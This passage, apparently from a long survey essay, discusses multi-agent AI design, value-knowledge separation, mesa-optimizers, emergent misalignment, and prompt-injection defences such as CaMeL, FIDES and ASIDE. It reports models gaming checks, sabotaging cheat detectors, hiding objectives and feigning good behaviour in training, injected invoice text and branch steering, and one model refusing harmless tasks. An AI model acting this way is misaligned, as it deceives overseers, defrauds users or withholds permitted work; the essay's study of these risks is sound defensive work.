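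A language model, by contrast, needs no new training to use a stated purpose, which may take only one sentence. In one of Feng and colleagues' runs, the user wanted to save the lofts in the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had rates for 18 postal codes. It asked a sub-agent to look up the remaining 12 and find the lowest rate of all, but did not pass on the 18. The lowest of the 12 was 12.17. Because its instructions called for a comparison across every postal code, the sub-agent requested the missing figures, and one of them was 3.44. If the subgoal had been only to find the lowest rate among the 12, the sub-agent could have completed it correctly and still sent the user to the wrong area.

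More context isn't always better, though. In another run, the orchestrator passed on a guessed website address, and the sub-agent wasted its effort on an essay-writing service. In AOrchestra's small trial, passing on selected context also worked slightly better than passing on everything.

A sub-agent that knows the purpose may also pursue it by doing work that belongs to another part or that nobody authorised. POrchestra's instructions for GAIA and GAIA2 therefore include the user's original task but tell the sub-agent to concentrate on its own part. On GAIA2, where an unwanted email counts as an error, the sub-agent must complete only the assigned subtask and report new messages before taking any further action that changes something. It also receives only the tools the orchestrator has chosen and must request any others.

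This gives the sub-agent a broad view of the purpose but limited powers to act on it, which suits tasks where the orchestrator may leave something out. No one has yet tested whether the broad view is what helps. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of revising the subgoal and the context, but they never removed the original task from a sub-agent's instructions.

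## Keeping values apart from learned knowledge

Giving a sub-agent a subgoal doesn't determine how the whole system evaluates outcomes. The invoice assistant uses the finance department's table of scores for this, and Albus's robots used a value judgment element. Designers of systems that learn their own model of the world would like to keep this separation, with one part learning what is true and another ranking outcomes. But a simple ranking part may be unable to refer to the concepts in the learned model, and the learned part may acquire goals of its own.

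### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that the human brain already has such a division. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts without knowledge and learns from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs drives and reactions that the genes specify. In Byrnes's account, a decision takes six steps:

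1. A thought generator, roughly the cortex, settles on one thought, such as "I'm going to eat that candy". Perception and past learning limit the options. Someone looking at an empty desk can't think that they see a cat on it, but can think of standing up.
2. Hundreds or thousands of thought assessors each predict one signal from the steering subsystem. For the candy, one of them predicts a sweet taste very soon.
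3. The predictions form a scorecard, which always has the same entries, whatever the thought is about.
4. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It produces a valence, which is an overall verdict of good or bad, and may also release hormones or trigger reflexes.
5. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is low, the brain drops the thought and the generator produces another.
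6. The steering subsystem sends back the values that the assessors should have predicted, and they adjust. The generator learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

The scorecard is an interface between learned thoughts and circuits specified by genes. A thought is a complicated pattern in a code that each brain learns for itself, so genes cannot specify a circuit that reads it directly, but they can specify one that responds to a scorecard entry such as "sweet taste expected: high".

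One assessor predicts the valence itself, and the steering subsystem can either accept this guess or override it. Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment in which rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, unpleasantly salty water would squirt into their mouths. When researchers later deprived them of salt, the rats ran to the lever eagerly, although they had never tasted the water while short of salt. In Byrnes's reading, the learned guess was still "bad", but another assessor predicted the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem, which had detected the shortage, overrode the guess. The rats' values changed at once, without their having to learn anything new about the lever.

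Byrnes presents all this as his own view, not as settled neuroscience. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. His named opponents include the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. He also argues from AI that a learner needs a source of values. If the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of 0 for everything, it would make random moves forever, however much it could predict.

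That argument doesn't show that values stay separate once learning begins. The valence guess is learned, so an adult's wish for a particular job depends heavily on the learning subsystem. Byrnes compares the subsystems to interlocking gears in one machine and rejects the view that they are two competing agents.

### Fixed costs and goals on command

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a similar division for machines in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores the predicted states. An actor then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The cost module has two components. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change, while a trainable critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. For a state s, the total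 is

C(s) = Σ_i u_i IC_i(s) + Σ_j v_j TC_j(s)

where the IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms come from the critic, and u and v are weights. Another module, the configurator, prepares the rest of the system for the current task and adjusts these weights.

Suppose the invoice assistant has one cost for delay and one for the risk of a wrong payment. Paying at once has a delay cost of 1 and a risk cost of 4, while checking first has a delay cost of 3 and a risk cost of 1. With equal weights of 1, paying at once totals 5 and checking first totals 4, so the assistant checks first. If the configurator triples the weight on delay, the totals become 7 and 10, and the assistant pays at once. Neither the world model nor the hard-wired costs have changed. Protecting the cost functions from training therefore protects the system's values only if something also limits how far the configurator can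 move the weights. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn its job.

In "Work on Command", a user supplies the values while the system runs. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) gives the example of a factory system that is assembling one product when it receives an order to stop immediately. The order includes a specification of another product, a slightly different set of tools, and a list of defects and waste to avoid. To obey, the system needs causal knowledge that is independent of any task, such as the fact that a certain glue takes ten minutes to set.

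Steunebrink and colleagues set three requirements. Users must be able to state goals and constraints in a language that refers to the state of the world. The system must combine these with its causal knowledge to compute plans and control signals. It must also redo this immediately whenever the goals or the knowledge change.

Steunebrink and colleagues argue that a deployed deep-learning model cannot work this way because its parameters no longer change. This objection is now weak for goals, since an orchestrator with fixed parameters can switch to a new written instruction immediately. It still partly applies to knowledge, because such a model does not store what it learns after deployment in its parameters. Steunebrink and colleagues say they have implemented Holon, but they report no experiments with it. Their factory is also a favourable case, because its goals concern parts, positions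 and defects, which engineers can name in advance.

### Pointing at a learned concept

Suppose the finance department wants to add "fraud: −100" to the invoice assistant's table. The assistant's learned model may distinguish fraudulent invoices well, but it uses a pattern spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers, and retraining could change that pattern. A simple judge can read an amount or an account number, but it has no entry for fraud to read.

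One reply in discussions of Byrnes's work was that a fixed judge can express only simple goals. A simple circuit can detect sugar on the tongue, but nobody can write a detector for human flourishing. Byrnes has no code for one either, and proposes instead to learn the connection between the judge and the concept.

One way is to choose new thought assessors. An AI system doesn't need predictions of goosebumps, so programmers could instead train assessors for "this plan involves me being honest" or "this plan will lead to a better solar panel". People would label videos second by second to show when each assessor should respond. Byrnes also suggests adding as many as 30,000 more assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, which would not influence decisions and would only help programmers monitor the system's thoughts.

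The judge must then combine the scores, and adding them is risky. A plan that scores −20 for honesty and +30 for usefulness totals 10, and beats a plan that scores 4 on each, which totals 8. A rule that no score may fall below 0 would exclude the dishonest plan.

Videos also create what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob can teach an assessor to respond to deception by anyone. If the assessor penalises all deception, the system might try to control other people's behaviour, when the designers only wanted the system itself not to deceive. Programmers could instead label the system's own actions, but this might teach it to avoid getting caught.

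Another way is to wait until the system has learned a concept and then attach value to it directly. Byrnes sets this out in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. His analogy is a person who suddenly comes to adore the moon. The person's knowledge hasn't changed, but every thought that involves the moon is now more attractive. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If "moon" has a value of 10, everything else has a value of 0, and the moon makes up 60% of the thought of a moon poster, that thought has a value of 6. For an AI system, programmers would find the pattern of activity associated with the words "human flourishing" and give it a very high value.

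Byrnes's plan comes with a list of ways it could fail:

- The pattern may stand for "someone in a video is saying these words".
- As the system learns more, the things it once grouped under the concept may no longer belong together.
- Useful intermediate steps will acquire value too, and the program has no fundamental distinction between these and final goals.
- Programmers have to make the change after the system has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist.

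Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more hopeful and ranks it among the most specific and practical plans. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still called it one of two "sketchy" ideas he had held since at least 2022.

Byrnes thinks the system would not deceive itself into believing that people were already flourishing, because it would judge that plan to be bad by its present values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not be satisfied with a paper circle on the ceiling. A commenter on the plan replied that people accept such substitutes all the time. For example, someone who values harmony may avoid the arguments that would restore it, and resist correction because conflict is bad by their current values. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason to expect a concept to persist, whether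 or not it was the right one.

The claim that only simple goals are possible is true of hand-written judges. A learned connection allows richer goals, but it is itself learned knowledge. If programmers freeze the assessors, the world model may change until "fraud" refers to something else. If they let the assessors keep learning, training can change the system's values. Byrnes suggests watching for signs that a concept is breaking down, such as assessors that disagree in new ways, and rejecting any plan that produces such signs. He expects that programmers would turn the caution down if it kept the system from doing anything.

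Better tools for reading learned models would help. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes focusing on the world model alone, in the hope that its contents have a consistent format that would let people interpret them all together. In the new version of his series, Byrnes doubts that such tools are enough on their own. A model could have millions of entries, and some, like a good salesperson's instincts, may be hard to put into words. The model also keeps changing, and a company that stops to inspect it may lose to competitors that don't.

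### Whether a parser is only a parser

So far the learned part has been a source of knowledge with no goals of its own. Armstrong (2015), in *Intelligence modules*, questioned whether designers could count on that. He was discussing a then-unpublished idea from the engineer Eric Drexler to divide an AI system into separate modules for motivation, probability estimates, world models, language understanding and so on. He pointed out that a module that parses sentences might consist of a general intelligence motivated to understand language. It could pass every parsing test and still, given the chance, persuade people to write to it in simpler sentences.

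He also worried that a parser might work only with the other modules in its own system. His post lists more than a dozen possible remedies, five of which appear here.

| Proposed test | Can developers run it? | How a hidden general intelligence would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Use the shortest program that does the job | Only approximately, by training smaller and smaller networks until accuracy falls | It might pass |
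| Add noise to the data or alter the modules slightly | Yes | It would pass |
| Connect the parser to other modules | Yes, with modules that exist | It would pass |
| Check that turning it into something else would take large changes | Approximately, by measuring how much retraining it needs to learn to plan | It would fail |
| Check that it gets worse if the world it reads about changes, but not if the same facts are presented differently | Yes, with invented texts | It might fail by adapting too well |

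Drexler's main idea was to use the shortest program. No general procedure can find it, though developers can compare the sizes of programs they already have. A short program is also not necessarily narrow, because a program that can learn anything might be shorter than one that contains every rule and exception of English grammar.

Adding noise and changing the neighbouring modules are practical tests, but they detect a parser that fits its surroundings too closely. A general intelligence would cope with both better than an ordinary parser. The last two tests in the table check for excess ability, and developers could try them today. A large language model used as a parser would fail the retraining test badly, because a little further training, or just a new prompt, gives it a different job.

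Some of Armstrong's other proposals aren't practical. One would make an AI system design the modules while it falsely believes that the programmer taking its dictation will die before building them. Another would give the module to an AI system with the opposite motivation, and check that changing a few bits would not make the module useful to that system. Even the practical tests only measure what a module can do, so a parser with a hidden goal would pass them if it behaved normally during testing.

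### Services with bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed the idea into a general account of advanced AI. He argues that people need services, such as translation or engineering design, and that a large enough collection of services could do everything expected of a single superintelligent agent. The collection would include services that develop new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system would do better work if it knew more about history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps more than any person knows. But each job ends when the system returns the translated text, so nothing in the task rewards it for gaining resources or protecting itself for later. Drexler concludes that broad knowledge and high intelligence don't by themselves produce strategic behaviour.

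He also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer. If training rewards both translation quality and low computation, it penalises any computation that doesn't improve the translation. A general intelligence would waste computation on its own plans, and training should remove that waste. This directly answers Armstrong's worry, but it depends on the plans requiring a lot of computation and being useless for translation. If a general planning ability also helped with difficult texts, the same training pressure could preserve it.

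Drexler separates developing a system from using it. A deployed translator doesn't redesign itself, so its developers can test a stable product. They can also restrict its information and computing resources from outside, even if nobody understands how it works internally. He acknowledges that his model brings many risks of its own and that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. He also acknowledges that researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

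### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate the AI system from everyone who acts on its answers. Their proposed Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to state how probable something is and to have no preference about what happens next.

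The system should average over competing theories instead of trusting the best one. Suppose it judges with 90% confidence that a supplier is honest, in which case paying causes harm 1% of the time. The other theory, that the supplier is a fraud, has a probability of 10% and predicts harm 80% of the time. The probability of harm is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089

or about 9%, although the most likely theory alone gives 1%. One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems, which would block any action whose probability of harm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5%, it would block this payment. People would choose the limit, so that value judgement would stay outside the predictor.

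Ordinary language models also learn by prediction, but they predict what people write, and people have goals. Byrnes argues in a comment that a story about a kind character and one about a villain pretending to be kind might have the same words until page 72, so a model that imitates such stories could produce either character. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by explaining text instead of imitating it. Given the sentence "this supplier is reliable", it should first infer that someone wrote the sentence, and then consider why.

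In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on the design. The original paper proposes the design without building a full-scale system, so it leaves open whether such a predictor could match the abilities of current models. A user could turn even a perfect predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably bring about some result, then taking that action. The goal would then come from the user and the surrounding program, as it does in Work on Command, and the predictor's lack of goals wouldn't make the combination safe.

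A prediction can also affect what it predicts. If the assistant forecasts that a supplier will go bankrupt and every customer acts on the forecast, the supplier may go bankrupt as a result. Training that rewards accurate forecasts could then favour self-fulfilling ones. Designers can reduce this risk by scoring the predictor only on past events, or by asking it what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

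### Pressure towards agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI designs without goals, even ones that work, will lose out to agents. He is responding to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed Google Maps as a model for advanced AI. Google Maps calculates a good route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it.

Gwern's economic argument is that people who approve each step slow the system down. If a clerk's approval takes half the time needed to process an invoice, even an infinitely fast assistant can only double the rate. The better the assistant gets, the more its owner gains by removing the clerk. The clerk may also stop being useful. People improved the play when they first teamed up with chess programs, but Gwern reports that from about 2007, teams increasingly lost through human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

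He also argues that systems that choose actions learn better. They can pick the most informative examples, look more closely at unclear parts of an image, decide how long to compute, and run experiments. Finally, he argues that an agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can decline to act. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

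That last step compares the best possible performance of the agent and the tool. It doesn't show that an agent that can act harmlessly will do so, and a buyer who cares about rare disasters may still prefer the tool. The argument about learning also uses "action" very broadly. A translation network that gives more weight to some words than others is selecting how to compute, but it needs no goal about the outside world. Drexler's services could use all these techniques and still have bounded tasks.

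Drexler partly agrees with the economic argument. He expects markets and armies to hand fast tactical decisions to AI systems, but sees much less reason to hand over strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Byrnes sides more with Gwern. He thinks a system with no preferences about the future would be safer, but would accomplish little and lose to a competitor's less cautious design. He thinks a mix of preferences is possible, since people care about both results and how they behave, and human societies have still developed science.

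The orchestrators of 2025 and 2026 fit part of each view. Developers built controllers that choose actions and pursue goals over dozens of steps, as Gwern expected, but they also kept many tools, from search to program execution, as services that return a result and stop. Gwern's argument is mainly about which arrangement earns more money, which is a separate question from which is safer.

### Objectives that training leaves behind

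Market pressure works through people's decisions about what to build, but a component could also get an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe how this could happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for parameters that score well. On a task that rewards planning, it may find a network that itself searches through options and ranks them by some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to produce good scores during training, so it may differ from the one the designers intended.

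Suppose the company trains a field extractor and rewards it whenever the line amounts match the total. An extractor that aims to report the true amounts and one that aims to make the numbers match will both do well. They behave differently when an invoice contains a real error, because the second changes an amount to hide it. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective.

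Byrnes expects programmers to write the planning and learning procedures themselves, so that the learned part only has to store and update a model of the world. He doubts that a second planner would develop inside that part. The risk is greater when training produces the whole procedure, as it does in monolithic language models and the modules developers make from them.

There is now good evidence that training can produce an internal planner that nobody programmed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without a built-in planner or world model. They could read from its internal activity the routes it would later take and the directions in which it would push the boxes, and when they altered that activity, its behaviour changed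 to match. However, the planner pursued the goal it had been trained on, and the network was an agent from the start.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines a model closer to a pure predictor, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, "rabbit" was active inside it as a candidate for the last word. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The model therefore planned ahead even though it produced text one word at a time. But the plan covered a single line of verse, and after training the model to predict text, Anthropic had trained it further to be an assistant, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone leads to goals in the outside world.

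Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50%.

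A company that fine-tunes a large model as a code-writing module could therefore change much more than how the module writes code. The hostile answers don't show that the model had a lasting goal, though, because it may have been imitating a kind of character from its training text. A small parser trained from scratch on labelled sentences would have no such characters to imitate, which is a reason to prefer small, purpose-built modules over adapted general ones.

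Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), describes a case closer to the extractor that makes numbers match. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to. When asked to help write a cheat detector, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this other misbehavior, though the model still cheated. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so 12% is not an estimate for ordinary models.

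If a module has its own objective, inspectors may be able to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scores answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. A company that rents its modules over the internet has the same limited access as the fourth team.

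## Preventing the data being processed from directing the system

A module with no goals of its own can still pass on someone else's, as when the invoice assistant's image reader returns a forger's "Pre-approved" line to an orchestrator. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a language model follows text as an instruction that it should only process as data. Preventing this requires a separation that lets data change the next step only through approved channels.

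### Instructions and data in one stream

Older kinds of software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a processor can block the execution of anything in a region of memory reserved for data. A language model has no such region, and its instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the invoice all arrive as one sequence of tokens. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary model also starts from the same representation of a word wherever it appears. The model has to infer from context whether the word is part of an instruction to follow or data to process, and it learns to do this only imperfectly.

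Developers can mark the data, tell the model which part is data, train it to resist instructions in the data, or filter the incoming text. Some recent models resist much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, in which an orchestrator and two to four sub-agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With no defence outside the model, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, because participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested. Attackers can also keep trying until something works, so a low rate of successful attacks is less reassuring than a low rate of accidents would be.

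In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) look for designs that stay safe even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text, once a model has read it, must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

### Two models with different powers

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program stores what the quarantined model returns and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as TOTAL. The privileged model can then order a payment of TOTAL without seeing the amount, and the program fills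 in the value when it makes the payment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as one of six patterns. In a stricter one, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. Another suits an assistant that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is one of those invoices. At worst, a malicious file is included in the email, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a real invoice.

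The two-model pattern protects the choice of tools better than it protects the values the tools receive. If the quarantined model returns a forger's account number, the privileged model will pass it to the payment tool without seeing it. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, published in 2025, to prevent this. Willison welcomed it as a correction to a flaw in his pattern, and said he was so positive partly because it built on his own work.

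### An invoice in CaMeL

Suppose a clerk writes, "Pay the attached invoice from Harlow Paper if its lines add up and the total is no more than 2,000. Otherwise ask me." CaMeL's privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python with these steps:

1. Look up Harlow Paper's bank account in the company's supplier records.
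2. Run the image reader on the invoice.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the line amounts and the total from the text.
4. If the lines add up to the total and the total is at most 2,000, pay the total to the account from step 1.
5. Otherwise, send the clerk a question.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others depends on their sources too. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developers allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags.

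Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from untrusted data. This would stop a forger, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice whose total it read from the page. The company needs a looser policy, which might treat the payment's possible arguments as follows.

| Argument | Where the value came from | Decision |
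|---|---|---|
| Account in the supplier records | The clerk's request and the company's records | Allow |
| Account printed on the invoice | The invoice | Deny |
| Total of 1,350 | The invoice, through the quarantined model | Allow, because it is under 2,000 |

The fraudulent line on the invoice now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call the payment tool. Even if the privileged model had planned to use the account printed on the invoice, the policy would have blocked the payment. The tags for readers protect secrets similarly, for example by stopping the assistant from emailing a supplier's bank details to someone who isn't allowed to see them.

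### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the system can follow only a plan that comes from the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs, but the data cannot add a step. In the example, the invoice can lead to step 4 or step 5, but no text on it can make the assistant do anything else.

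The guarantee doesn't make the values true. If Harlow Paper charges 1,800 for goods worth 1,350 and the lines add up, the invoice passes every check and the assistant overpays by 450. The policy checks where the total came from, not whether it is right. A misleading document can also cause the quarantined model to return a wrong value, which can lead the program into a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" when it is deliberate.

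These protections have two further gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies, so a value keeps its trusted tag even though an untrusted condition affected it. Better tracking could fix this implementation fault. The second gap is part of the design, because the privileged model trusts the user's request. The protections therefore do not help if the clerk pastes untrusted text into that request.

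Fixing the plan in advance also limits what the system can do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. Sending someone the three latest emails is such a task if the program passes them on by name. Paying the invoice depends on the data, but only in ways the planner can foresee and write down as branches. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is much harder to plan in advance, because the user has let the contents of the list determine the actions.

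### The cost in completed tasks

*AgentDojo*, the benchmark that MultiAgentDojo adapts, has 97 harmless tasks and 35 goals for attackers. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL nearly eliminates attacks on AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss of task performance in their multi-agent version of the benchmark. They compared undefended systems, systems in which every agent ran CaMeL separately, and systems using their own extension, multi-CaMeL. Each cell gives the share of harmless tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

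| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1%, 1.5% | 53.6%, 0.0% | 52.6%, 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6%, 0.0% | 73.2%, 0.0% | 66.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4%, 36.1% | 38.1%, 0.5% | 24.7%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3%, 24.6% | 42.3%, 0.4% | 26.8%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8%, 2.1% | 13.4%, 0.0% | 7.2%, 0.0% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either defence. Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by about 21 points, although no attack had succeeded against that model without it. Only attacks outside the benchmark could therefore justify using the defence with GPT-5.5. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell less, from 87.5% to 79.5%.

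Most failures occurred because the program encountered something the planner had not anticipated. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when a result shows that it needs one. Sometimes a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates matched. The planner also must know the exact form of each tool's output before any tool runs, so the researchers added this information to the tool descriptions.

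These tests had the policies switched off, so they measure only the performance lost by fixing the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on the 97 original tasks, without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In most of the rest, the plan did not do what the user wanted. A company that wants to protect values as well as steps may therefore have to accept many interruptions or spend time writing policies that fit its work better.

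CaMeLoT checks the plan, which is a program, before any of it runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before approval". If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT's developers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test shows what the extra check adds but doesn't measure how often real plans need it.

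### Instructions that pass between agents

When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the few attacks that succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. An orchestrator's program may combine a value from an untrusted document with the written instruction for a sub-agent. The sub-agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can freely use one tool's output in a request to another.

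Multi-CaMeL gives each sub-agent's interface two channels. One carries the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries named values that the sub-agent's planner cannot see. For the invoice, the instruction might be "Pay the amount provided to the account provided", with both values in the second channel. The interpreter enforces the rule on instructions and keeps the tags on values as they move between agents. This makes it harder to apply the findings on sub-agents' instructions, where giving a sub-agent more of the information the orchestrator already had could prevent mistakes. The orchestrator can still pass on what it has found, but the sub-agent's planner cannot use it to choose the steps.

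### Plans that leave more room

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. Its planner can read trusted results directly, but the system replaces each untrusted result with a name. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this invoice offer a discount?" carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let it influence the next step. A free-text answer would stay untrusted.

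With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra mechanisms reduced task success by 6.3%, and some attacks succeeded. FIDES lets the planner open a hidden value when necessary, so its protection depends more on the policy than CaMeL's does.

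Computer-use agents, which look at a screen and click, are hard for both designs to handle. The same click action could close a window or delete a file, so a policy on tool calls has little to check. Foerster and colleagues still built a version of CaMeL whose planner never sees the screen. The planner writes a program that covers many contingencies. When the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with the planner's prediction, and the program then acts or takes another branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran.

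Foerster and colleagues report that the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when allowed five attempts at each task. Of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the defence, the protected system solved 62 in five attempts but only 31 in one. They also report an improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model that solved 60 of 339 tasks on its own. With the defence, it solved 77 in three attempts but only 51 in one, even with a separate planning model to help it.

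FIDES's step-by-step approach reached similar success rates on a sample of these tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many. Neither approach prevents branch steering. Foerster and colleagues added checks that compared the screen with the page's underlying code or consulted another model, but the checks still missed some attacks or raised too many false alarms.

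### A boundary inside the model

All these designs assume that the model itself cannot tell instructions from data reliably. Zverev and colleagues tried to make the model better at it. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. ASIDE leaves the list unchanged if the token belongs to the instructions. If the token belongs to the data, ASIDE takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

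(x, y) → (−y, x)

A 90-degree rotation turns the pair (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Every data token is rotated in the same way, so the distances between data tokens do not change and the model keeps much of what it has learned about how words relate. The rotation adds no parameters to train. The model needs some ordinary training on instructions and data to learn what the rotation means, but this training includes no examples of attacks.

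The SEP benchmark, which has 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, tests how well a model separates instructions from data by inserting an unrelated request into one or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the request when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Since a model could avoid obeying the data by doing very little, a separate usefulness score records how often it does what it should. ASIDE raised the separation scores of six models by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary versions with the same training, and in most cases hardly affected their usefulness. The ordinary versions already had markers around the data and a prompt that explained them.

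SEP's requests are not attacks, so Zverev and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded on indirect prompt injection benchmarks. These are the averages for the six models.

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | 45% | 36% |

Nearly all the improvement on StruQ-OOD came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The average attack rate for the other four models fell only from 50.2% to 49.4%. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to data tokens instead of rotating them, made almost no difference on average. When the researchers gave the inserted requests the representation meant for instructions, an ASIDE model carried them out almost twice as often. The rotation therefore affects what the model obeys, but the remaining attack rates are far too high for a system that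 can make payments.

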